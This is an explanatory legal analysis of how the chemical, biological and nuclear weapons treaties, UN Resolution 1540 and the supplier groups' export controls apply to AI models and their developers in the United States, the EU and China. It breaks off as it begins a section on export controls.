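# How AI misuse rules in the United States, the EU and China rely on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons law

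## What do the weapons treaties and export control regimes require?

Nonproliferation law consists of treaties, UN resolutions, export controls and national statutes meant to stop the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most of it is decades older than today's AI models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every UN member to keep all three kinds of weapon away from terrorists and other private actors. Two informal groups of exporting countries agree on which items need an export licence. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear ones.

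Governments in the United States, the European Union and China have begun telling AI developers to keep their models from helping anyone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AI documents often group these with radiological weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. But making a nerve agent to kill people was already a crime in most countries, as was knowingly helping someone do it. Developers might wonder what the older law requires and whom it applies to.

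The three treaties set out what governments have promised to prevent, and Resolution 1540 also places duties on governments. These duties reach a developer in California, Paris or Hangzhou only through the laws that its own government passes. The two supplier groups create no legal duties, but most industrial economies include the groups' lists in their export laws.

### Purposes, lists and catch-alls

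Nearly everything that goes into a chemical or biological weapon also has a peaceful use, so a simple ban on dangerous items is unworkable. Lawmakers control these "dual-use" items with three techniques, which most countries with developed controls combine.

The broadest rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, treats any toxic chemical or biological agent as a banned weapon if someone holds it for a hostile purpose, whether or not it is on a list. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect a city's water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone keeps it in a cylinder to drop on a village. The rule also covers new agents as soon as they are invented. Purpose is hard to prove, however, because a customs officer inspecting a drum of chemicals cannot see what the buyer intends to do with them.

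A control list avoids that difficulty by naming the particular agents, chemicals, equipment, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence. The Australia Group's lists, for instance, include fermenters because a sealed vessel that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The lists cover only fermenters that hold 20 litres or more, so an exporter can tell whether the rule applies without guessing at anyone's motives.

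A catch-all control can cover that smaller, unlisted fermenter. If the seller's government warns that the buyer may be working on biological weapons, the fermenter needs a licence too. In many countries, the seller's own knowledge of the buyer's plans has a similar effect. Purpose therefore matters again, but the legal test is what the exporter knows or has heard from the authorities, which is easier to establish than what a stranger abroad intends.

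### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has fifteen articles and no list of pathogens. Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is the biological version of the general-purpose criterion. A public health laboratory may keep anthrax to check its diagnostic kits. Australia's disease control agency, the Australian CDC, explains in its fact sheet for laboratories, *International conventions and agreements* (2026), that the convention does not prohibit the agents themselves. Article I also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

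Article I of the BWC does not mention the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war, and the parties to the BWC later agreed that their convention effectively bans it too.

Article III is the part of the BWC closest to the worry about AI, because it concerns helping others. States promise not to transfer the items covered by Article I to "any recipient whatsoever". They also promise not to assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. The second promise is narrower, since a lone terrorist is a recipient but not a state or an international organisation. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, uses the word "anyone" for the second promise, which is broader than the treaty's wording. The parties have narrowed the gap by declaring at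 review conferences that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and subnational levels. It is a separate question whether an AI model's answer could count as "assistance" at all.

Article IV requires each state to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the activities banned in Article I on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Each state chooses its own measures. According to the Australian CDC's fact sheet, Australia put the prohibitions into a criminal statute, the Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976, and handles the transfer rules of Article III through customs law.

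Article X, by contrast, requires states to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and gives them the right to take part in it. They must also carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development. Any government that restricts exports of biological know-how has to take these obligations into account.

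The BWC has no inspectors and no body to verify compliance. States are supposed to file annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. A state that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request. The Australian CDC judges that the lack of formal verification has limited the convention's effectiveness. Membership is still close to universal, with 189 states parties and four more signatories by UNODA's count.

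### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC covers similar ground at far greater length and, unlike the BWC, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under Article I, states undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. The CWC's clause on assistance is wider than the BWC's because "anyone" includes companies, cults and individuals.

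Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons by default. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. These chemicals and precursors are exempt only if they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

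The convention also has lists, called schedules, and it is easy to mistake them for the list of banned chemicals. They actually determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors may routinely visit. The Australian CDC describes them roughly as follows:

- Schedule 1 holds mainly blister agents and the deadlier nerve agents, which have no industrial use. Ricin, the poison in castor beans, is here too.
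- Schedule 2 holds mostly direct precursors to Schedule 1 chemicals. Industry uses them legitimately.
- Schedule 3 holds choking and blood agents, along with other precursors, all of which industry uses on a large scale.

Chlorine is on none of these schedules, but OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, and they treated the attack as a use of chemical weapons. Ricin falls under both the BWC, as a toxin of biological origin, and the CWC, as a toxic chemical.

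Article VI of the CWC applies the treaty to ordinary industry. It confirms that states may make and trade toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, requires them to ensure that nobody under their jurisdiction does so for other purposes, and subjects relevant plants to declarations and inspections. Australia, for example, requires permits for facilities that work with scheduled chemicals. It also requires yearly notifications from plants that make certain unscheduled organic chemicals. The Australian CDC says the risk from these plants lies in what they could produce if converted, rather than in the chemicals they make now.

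Article VII is the convention's main link to private conduct. Each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, including through criminal laws, and must extend those laws to its nationals abroad. It must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, and must report the laws it has passed. The OPCW advises governments that the amount of work depends on the country's constitution, its existing laws, the size of its chemical industry and whether it ever had a chemical weapons programme.

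By the end of July 2025, 166 of the 193 states parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported an implementing law, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Of those 166, 130 had a law covering everything in the OPCW's minimum set, which includes definitions, controls on chemicals, prohibitions, penalties and application to conduct abroad. The remaining 27 states parties had either passed no law or not reported one, and only nine of them answered the OPCW's questionnaire that year. The figures are self-reported, and some governments reported less complete coverage than in earlier years. The OPCW suspects this is partly because they keep poor records of their own legislation.

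Incomplete definitions are one of the recurring problems in national law. Some countries put the chemical weapons offence in a general penal code and cannot fit all the treaty's definitions there, though a clause importing them can solve this. The omission matters because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon includes the general-purpose criterion. If national law leaves out this criterion, a prosecutor may have only a list of named chemicals to work with.

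### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the chemical and biological weapons conventions, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not ban the weapons it covers for every party. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

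Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by UNODA, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. They also agree not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

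The assistance clause in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention terrorist groups or private persons. Article II contains no matching promise by non-nuclear-weapon states not to help others, so Germany's promise not to acquire a bomb, for example, does not cover advice to someone else's programme. These gaps reflect the negotiators' assumption in 1968 that the builders of bombs would be governments.

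Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It also restricts exports by all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states. They may not provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Suppliers drew up lists because somebody had to decide which equipment counts as especially designed or prepared.

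Like the BWC, the NPT balances its restrictions with protections for peaceful use. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information. The NPT has no equivalent of Article IV of the BWC or Article VII of the CWC, and it does not expressly require a party to make it a crime for private people to build a nuclear weapon or help build one.

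### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council filled much of that gap on 28 April 2004 with *Resolution 1540* (2004). It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a legal briefing from the London policy institute, records that the vote was unanimous and that the resolution binds all UN members. In effect, the Council legislated for every country, including those that had not joined some of the treaties.

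The main duties are in the first three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using such weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance the activity. Paragraph 3 requires states to set up domestic controls that account for sensitive items, protect them physically, police borders, and regulate exports, transit and re-export, with penalties for violations.

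The resolution defines a non-state actor broadly, as any individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority for the activity in question. This covers terrorist cells, private companies and individuals using a chatbot. Paragraph 2 also requires every UN member to outlaw assistance, which would include a firm knowingly helping a customer make a biological weapon. Each country decides how much the helper must have known.

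The footnote defining "related materials", which paragraph 3 controls, is the most relevant part for AI because it covers materials, equipment *and technology*. In export control law, technology generally means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so the term includes know-how as well as goods. The footnote covers an item only if it could help in designing, developing, producing or using the weapons, and if it also falls under a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement or appears on a national control list. Useful information that no treaty, arrangement or list covers is therefore outside the definition, even if it is very dangerous.

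The word "arrangements" seems to refer to bodies like the Australia Group. On that reading, the group's lists have a role in a binding resolution, even for countries that never joined the group. This supports only limited conclusions, because states must have "appropriate" controls over related materials, and that word gives each government wide discretion. In paragraph 6, which deals with control lists directly, the Council switches from "decides" to "calls upon", the wording it usually uses for requests rather than orders. Paragraph 5 also provides that nothing in the resolution alters any party's rights and obligations under the three treaties.

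Enforcement is light. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments on what they have done. The Council first gave the committee two years and has since extended its mandate to 2032. Chatham House's 2004 briefing predicted that the resolution's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide.

No treaty comparable to the BWC or the CWC bans radiological weapons, the R in CBRN, as a class. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its preamble mentions radioactive sources only in connection with a voluntary IAEA code. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires its parties to criminalise possessing radioactive material with intent to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

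### The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The supplier groups, rather than any of these texts, specify which fermenters or valves a customs office should stop. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a policy paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes biological controls as layers: Article III of the BWC contains the basic obligation, Resolution 1540 adds legal force, and the Australia Group's lists and guidelines detail how the controls operate.

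The Australia Group began in 1985. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces it to a UN investigation of chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that precursors and equipment had come from several Western countries. Australia, fourteen other countries and the European Commission formed the group and agreed on a common list to keep would-be proliferators from exploiting differences between national export rules. They added biological items in the early 1990s. There are now five lists, covering chemical weapons precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists include related technology and software. According to the group's *Activities* web page, the group controls 89 precursors.

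The Australia Group is not based on a treaty. In *Australia Group*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization guide, its secretariat describes it as an informal arrangement with no legally binding obligations, in which participants take all decisions by consensus. A new entry on one of the group's lists therefore takes effect in a country only when its government writes it into law. In 2024, for example, the United States amended its export regulations to cover automated peptide synthesisers, the chemical dipropylamine and the toxin neosaxitoxin. *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, attributes the changes to agreements that Australia Group members had reached at recent meetings.

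The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out how participants control exports of listed items. They cover intangible transfers, such as emailing a production protocol or explaining it over the phone, as well as physical shipments. A government that receives an application considers who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense, how good the receiving country's controls are and whether anyone has refused the same buyer before. It refuses the licence only if it judges that the goods are meant for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. After its plenary in Paris in June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) repeated that participants keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement.

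The guidelines also contain a catch-all for unlisted items. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter is already aware of such an intention, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Neither provision requires the exporter to investigate, so an exporter with no warning and no awareness can ship an unlisted item freely under these rules.

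Participants also have a "no undercut" policy. When one government has refused a licence for a listed item, another will not approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting that government. The policy does not cover refusals under national catch-all rules, so the protection is weakest for unlisted goods.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group follows much the same model for nuclear trade. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, made with plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 participating governments make decisions by consensus and also apply the group's guidelines through national licensing. One part of the guidelines contains a "trigger list" of nuclear material and of equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Exports of listed items trigger a demand for IAEA safeguards. The other part covers dual-use goods, such as certain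 machine tools and high-strength alloys, and includes a catch-all for unlisted items.

### Who has accepted what

The United States, China and the EU's member states have nearly all of this law in common. The main difference is the Australia Group.

| | United States | China | The EU's 27 member states | The EU itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Party since 1975 | Party since 1984 | All are parties | Not a party |
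| CWC | Party since 1997 | Party since 1997 | All are parties | Not a party |
| NPT | Party since 1970, as a nuclear-weapon state | Party since 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state | All are parties: France as a nuclear-weapon state, the other 26 as non-nuclear-weapon states | Not a party |
| Resolution 1540 | Bound as a UN member | Bound as a UN member | All bound as UN members | Not a UN member |
| Australia Group | Participant since 1985 | Not a participant | All participate | Participant since 1985, with full voting rights |
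| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Founding participant | Participant since 2004 | All participate | Observer, through the European Commission |

The EU cannot join the NPT or the two conventions because they are open only to states, though all its members have joined. The Australia Group is informal and so more flexible about who takes part. Brockmann counts the EU as a participant with full voting rights, alongside 42 countries. The EU's seat matters in practice because a single EU regulation sets the export control rules for dual-use goods in all 27 member states, although national authorities issue most of the licences. On the nuclear side, the EU's sister body Euratom and the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states are parties to the safeguards agreement that Article III of the NPT requires of those states.

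China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for more than twenty years, but it is not among the 43 Australia Group members listed in Unbound Medicine's reference entry *Australia Group (AG)*. It has also objected to export control groups of this kind in UN debates. Article III of the BWC, Article I of the CWC and Resolution 1540 still require China to control chemical and biological exports, but it draws up its own lists and makes its own licensing decisions. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a large fermenter to a suspicious buyer, for example, the United States has agreed to consult Germany before approving the same sale, while China has made no such commitment. All three governments take part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has a similar consultation rule for listed machine tools that could serve a nuclear weapons programme.

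## Do the treaty bans cover an AI model that helps someone make a weapon?

The bans in the BWC, the CWC and the NPT do not mention software. Their drafters had germs, gases and bombs in mind, so lawyers have to work out whether the wording covers a chatbot that explains how to make such weapons. A model might itself be a prohibited item, as an anthrax sprayer is. If it isn't, supplying it might still be prohibited assistance. Even if the company behind it has done nothing wrong, its government may have a duty to regulate it.

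For general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, the bans cover less than their broad wording suggests. Such a model is almost certainly not a prohibited item, and a company that offers it to the public usually lacks the knowledge required for an assistance offence. Governments must outlaw knowing help with these weapons, but each can decide under the treaties how closely to supervise AI companies.

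### Is the model itself a banned item?

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins held without a peaceful justification, along with "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use them for hostile purposes. A language model is not an agent or toxin, so it would have to fall into the second group, whose terms the convention does not define. "Equipment" looks like the best fit, since export control law already lets governments license software, as it does fermenters.

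The parties to the BWC have also read Article I broadly. The *Final Document* of their Fourth Review Conference (1996) applied it to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and genome studies. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) confirmed that it covers new science and technology from any relevant field, not only biology. Machine learning for protein design could count as such a field. These declarations carry legal weight because anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account what its parties have later agreed about its meaning.

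This argument is weak because the treaty's wording covers only equipment designed to *use* an agent for hostile purposes, such as a crop duster refitted to spray anthrax. Advice on growing anthrax helps someone make the agent, which is an earlier stage. A general-purpose model is also not designed for hostile purposes, since its developer built it to write code, draft letters and answer homework questions. The declarations bring new agents under the ban whatever technology produced them, but they do not turn each technology into a weapon. If they did, a DNA synthesiser would be banned equipment too, and Article X, which protects peaceful biology, would make little sense. The narrower reading of "equipment" is much stronger, though it would still cover software that a military commissions to plan the release of a pathogen over a city.

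The CWC is even harder to apply to an AI model. Its definition of a chemical weapon has three parts: toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm with them, and equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with employing those munitions. The general-purpose criterion applies to the chemicals, and the OPCW's summary of it begins with "any chemical". It therefore doesn't cover an AI model, which consists of weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it. Software for aiming gas shells could conceivably count as equipment, but software that plans a chemical synthesis could not, because employing a munition means using it against someone.

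There is also a practical reason to leave a model's abilities out of the definition. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, recommends that OPCW staff explore AI tools that search for new routes to nerve agents, particularly routes that start from chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules. The results could reveal gaps in the inspection system. Protection against chemical weapons is a permitted purpose, but a rule that treated every model with this ability as a weapon would cover the inspectors' own tools.

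A model can still be part of a breach, because both conventions ban developing weapons as well as possessing them. In a chapter on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a compendium from the EU's network of non-proliferation think tanks, Marc-Michael Blum notes that developing and producing chemical weapons violates the CWC whether or not AI supports the work. A defence ministry that trained a model to design a nerve agent for its army would therefore breach the convention by developing a weapon, whether or not the model itself counts as one. It is harder to tell when the breach begins, because neither convention defines development or sets the point at which research turns into it.

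The CWC's permitted purposes also make the boundary less clear, because they include law enforcement. Blum thinks some states may use AI to develop incapacitating agents while claiming the work is for riot control or medicine. Ghionis (2025), a University of Sussex researcher whose remarks the OPCW published, warns of "creeping legitimisation", in which AI applications help make practices at the edge of the convention seem normal. The parties clarified part of this boundary in 2021, when they decided by vote that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

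Two papers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, disagree about whether the BWC's definition of a biological weapon can cope with AI. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, call the definition resilient and future-proof because it depends on intent. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that technology is outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum", and that it should be expanded to cover cyber-biothreats and harm to infrastructure. Bijl and colleagues have the better case about the weapon itself, because a pathogen that someone designs with AI and keeps for a hostile purpose already falls under Article I. But their argument does not settle what duties the AI's supplier has, and an accountability vacuum is easier to find there. Adding AI tools to the definition would not fill it if the test still depended on purpose,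 because a developer's purpose is usually innocent.

### Is supplying a model banned assistance?

All three treaties and Resolution 1540 also forbid certain kinds of help. The differences in their wording matter more for AI than they did for centrifuges or nerve gas precursors, because a chatbot's customers are mostly private individuals.

| Clause | Who makes the promise | What it rules out | Who must not receive it |
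|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, Article I | Every party | Assisting, encouraging or inducing, "in any way" | Anyone |
| BWC, Article III, on assistance | Every party | Assisting, encouraging or inducing, "in any way" | A state, group of states or international organisation |
| BWC, Article III, on transfers | Every party | Handing over the agents, weapons and equipment in Article I | Any recipient whatsoever |
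| NPT, Article I, on assistance | The five nuclear-weapon states | Assisting, encouraging or inducing, "in any way" | A non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | Every UN member | Any form of support | Non-state actors who try to obtain or use the weapons |

The words "in any way" are broad enough to cover advice. In 2018 German police arrested an Islamic State supporter in Cologne who had made small amounts of ricin without any scientific or laboratory experience. Contacts in Tunisia had sent him instructions over a messaging platform. Blum, who describes the case in Reinhold and colleagues, thinks an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have provided similar instructions. If government officials had sent those messages, most people would readily call it assistance, and it is hard to see why the same text would not be assistance if a model generated it.

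But the promises in the table bind governments, and most AI models belong to companies. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out when a state is responsible for private conduct. Broadly, a company's acts count as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Licensing a company or buying its products is not enough. For example, France would not be assisting anyone if a commercial chatbot in Paris gave a stranger advice about a nerve agent. It would be assisting a foreign weapons programme if French officials told the company to open its model to that programme.

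The BWC has a further gap even where a government acts directly. If a ministry runs its own biology model and lets a lone extremist use it, Article III's clause on assistance does not cover help to such a person, and its clause on transfers covers only the items in Article I, not advice. The parties' declarations about subnational recipients leave open whether Article III also covers know-how, though the 2011 review conference's call for controls on all transfers "relevant to the Convention" favours a broad reading. Under either reading, the ministry would breach paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540.

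The nuclear clause is narrower still, because it only bars nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear-weapon states build a bomb. A French ministry that used an AI model to give such help would violate it, but a German ministry would not. If either ministry helped a private group, it would breach Resolution 1540 but not the clause.

None of these clauses specifies what the helper must know. The International Law Commission's rule for a state that helps another state break the law requires the helper to know the circumstances. That rule was not written for chatbots or private recipients, but it is a sensible guide, so even a state-run chatbot would not put its government in breach merely by answering someone whose plans nobody knew. Someone could argue that ignorance is no excuse under the CWC, because its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to give such help. But a state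 university that published a chemistry textbook would then violate the convention whenever a terrorist learned something from it.

### What must a government do about a private developer?

Treaty duties apply to companies through national law, and the CWC's duties are the clearest. The CWC bars states from assisting "anyone" with a chemical weapon, so Article VII requires them to prohibit companies from doing so too. A country does not need a special offence if its ordinary rules on accomplices already cover the helper.

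Article IV of the BWC does not mention assistance, but its duty to "prevent" work on biological weapons may require more than a criminal law, which mostly applies after someone has acted. Smith and colleagues include regulations, codes of conduct and good practices among the measures states use to carry out the convention. The 2011 BWC Review Conference called for countries' criminal laws to also cover their citizens and companies abroad, where their constitutions allow it. Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw private assistance with nuclear weapons too.

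These duties require a state to pass the necessary laws, enforce them and take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard lawyers call due diligence. A state that has done so does not breach them just because a criminal succeeds. *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the same standard in the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. It concludes that states must regulate how technology companies design and develop military AI but need not guarantee that the companies always comply. Coco and Dias's *'Handle with Care'* (2023) treats due diligence as a way to manage AI risks under international law more generally.

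The comparison with the laws of war is imperfect because Article VII of the CWC requires states to pass a specific criminal law. A state without that law is in breach, however reasonable its other efforts are. Once the law is in place, due diligence is the most likely test for any further duty, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what governments know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Governments can no longer claim to be unaware of that possibility, though they can still argue that its size is unclear, since the same report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk.

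One precedent for regulation of this kind is the screening of orders by companies that make DNA. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that this screening is consistent with the BWC because it controls access to prohibited sequences without hampering peaceful work, and recommends that the parties recognise this explicitly. The argument applies to AI in principle, but chats are harder to screen. A seller can compare the sequence in a DNA order with those of known pathogens, whereas a chat may contain only a question with several possible motives.

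The OPCW's advisers discuss three measures for companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical syntheses: checking who the users are and what they want, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. They also want the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries. Their idea of misuse is broader than the treaty ban because it includes accidents and ignorance as well as malice. These are proposals, and the advisers accept that the OPCW has no mandate to govern AI misuse.

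Sofi (2026) concludes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to hand over its safety evaluations, and that AI companies have no international obligations. This is correct about international law, but the treaties require countries to pass national laws, and companies have obligations under those. Police with a suspect can demand records that the OPCW cannot. Sofi's argument is stronger for the months before release, when a company is testing a model and nobody has yet committed an offence that police could investigate.

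### What does a developer have to know?

National laws typically make it an offence to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical or biological weapon, or to help someone else do so. Whether the helper is guilty usually depends on their state of mind. In English law, an accomplice must intend to help and know the facts that make the other person's conduct a crime. The UK's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 builds on those rules to cover people who aid or incite a foreigner to make such weapons abroad. Germany's War Weapons Control Act is stricter because it also punishes people who promote such work through gross negligence.

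A company with millions of users knows that one of them may be dangerous, but not which one or what he is planning. English law requires something closer to that specific knowledge. Internal tests showing that a model can help with nerve agents prove that the company knew about this ability, but not that it knew about a particular user.

An AI system also cannot always tell from the conversation what a user intends. In Reinhold and colleagues, Blum imagines a user who asks for an innovative way to spray farmland with as little pesticide as possible. The user could be a farmer or someone looking for a way to spread a chemical agent, and it is unclear how an AI system would tell them apart. Many national biological weapons laws rest on a similar distinction between civilian and hostile uses. *Technology threatening biosecurity* (Walker-Munro, 2026) examines the challenges that generative AI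 and synthetic biology pose for such laws and recommends more targeted government intervention.

The developer's position changes if it keeps answering a user after an employee reads a chat in which that user describes an attack, or if it trains and sells a version of the model meant for making banned agents. Other cases are less clear, such as when an automated filter flags a conversation but no employee opens it. Whether the company "knows" what the filter detected depends on how a country attributes knowledge to companies and whether its courts treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

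Criminal liability that depends on knowledge gives AI companies an incentive not to monitor their users. A company that monitors conversations may learn something that exposes it to prosecution, while a company that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, never sees the conversations. If criminal law were the only control, the company that monitored less would carry the smaller legal risk. Governments therefore have good reason to impose separate safety duties that do not depend on knowledge of a particular user.

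### Could the treaty parties settle the question?

The BWC's parties could agree that know-how generated by a model falls under Article III, or that Article IV requires some oversight of AI developers. They could do this through a declaration at a review conference, without amending the convention. But their last agreed article-by-article declaration dates from 2016, well before the current generation of chatbots. When they tried again, the committee reviewing each article could not reach consensus, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

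That conference did set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its conclusions by consensus and send them to the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027, or to an earlier special conference if the parties request one. A single government can therefore block a new understanding in the working group or at the conference.

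The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has been briefing diplomats on AI with the convention's small support unit. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) summarises a session on AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. Its *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a session on general-purpose systems, with speakers from the EU's AI Office and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Both summaries discuss risk, policy and implementation, but neither takes a position on whether a model falls within a particular article. That may be sensible, because governments can agree to supervise developers without first agreeing that the convention obliges them to. However, it also gives a government that prefers not to act an easier excuse.

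### A nerve agent request across a border

Suppose a man in Belgium wants to attack a railway station and asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent. A Canadian company developed the model and runs it on servers in Canada. Both countries are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

Belgian criminal law, not the Chemical Weapons Convention, binds the man directly. If the chatbot refuses and he gives up, his liability depends on Belgium's rules on attempts and on preparing terrorist acts. If he gets usable instructions and buys the ingredients, he may already have acquired a chemical weapon in the legal sense, even before he makes any nerve agent, because the convention's definition includes precursors meant for a prohibited purpose.

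If nobody at the company saw the exchange, the company has probably committed no weapons offence. It helped the man in the everyday sense of the word, but it neither knew of an attack nor intended to help with one. It may still have broken a separate AI safety rule, or it may face a lawsuit from victims. If the man were in Germany and German law applied to the company, prosecutors could at least argue that releasing the model without basic safeguards was grossly negligent. If a Canadian employee had read the man's plan and let the chatbot keep helping him, both the employee and the company could face charges as accomplices.

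Belgium has not breached the convention just because the man tried to make a weapon there. It would be in breach if it had never outlawed his conduct, or if it knew about him and made no serious effort to stop him. Canada has not assisted him, since the company's acts are not Canada's. But Canada must outlaw knowingly helping anyone with a chemical weapon, and enforce that law against the company if the evidence supports it. Article VII also requires Canada to give Belgium appropriate legal assistance, which here would probably mean helping Belgian investigators obtain the chat logs.

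The answer changes if either government is involved. If the man worked for a secret Belgian weapons programme, Belgium would violate Article I whatever software he used. If Canadian officials instructed the company to help him, Canada would violate it too.

If the man had instead downloaded an open-weight model from the same company and run it on his own laptop, his liability would be the same. But the company would have no chat to read, and Canada would have no logs to hand over. Only the model would have crossed the border, perhaps months before he thought of attacking anyone.

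## When does sharing a model, its answers or its chips count as a controlled export?

Export controls cover know-how as well as goods. An engineer in Boston who emails a colleague in Brazil unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin has made an export. She may need a licence even if they both work on medicines, because the rules apply even when nobody is planning a weapon.

An AI company can give foreigners access to a model by publishing the weights, sending them privately to an office abroad, or keeping them in the country and answering questions over the internet. A data centre owner can also rent chips to a foreign company that trains its own model. Published weights are usually outside US export control. Sending closed weights abroad is an export, but it seldom needs a licence now that the United States has dropped its one rule aimed at them. Answers and rented chips are harder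 to classify because lawmakers wrote most of the definitions with blueprints and machines in mind.

### Software, know-how and what counts as sending them abroad

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They define software as a collection of programs and technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has nearly the same definitions in Annex I, its control list. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technologies and services, along with related technical data.

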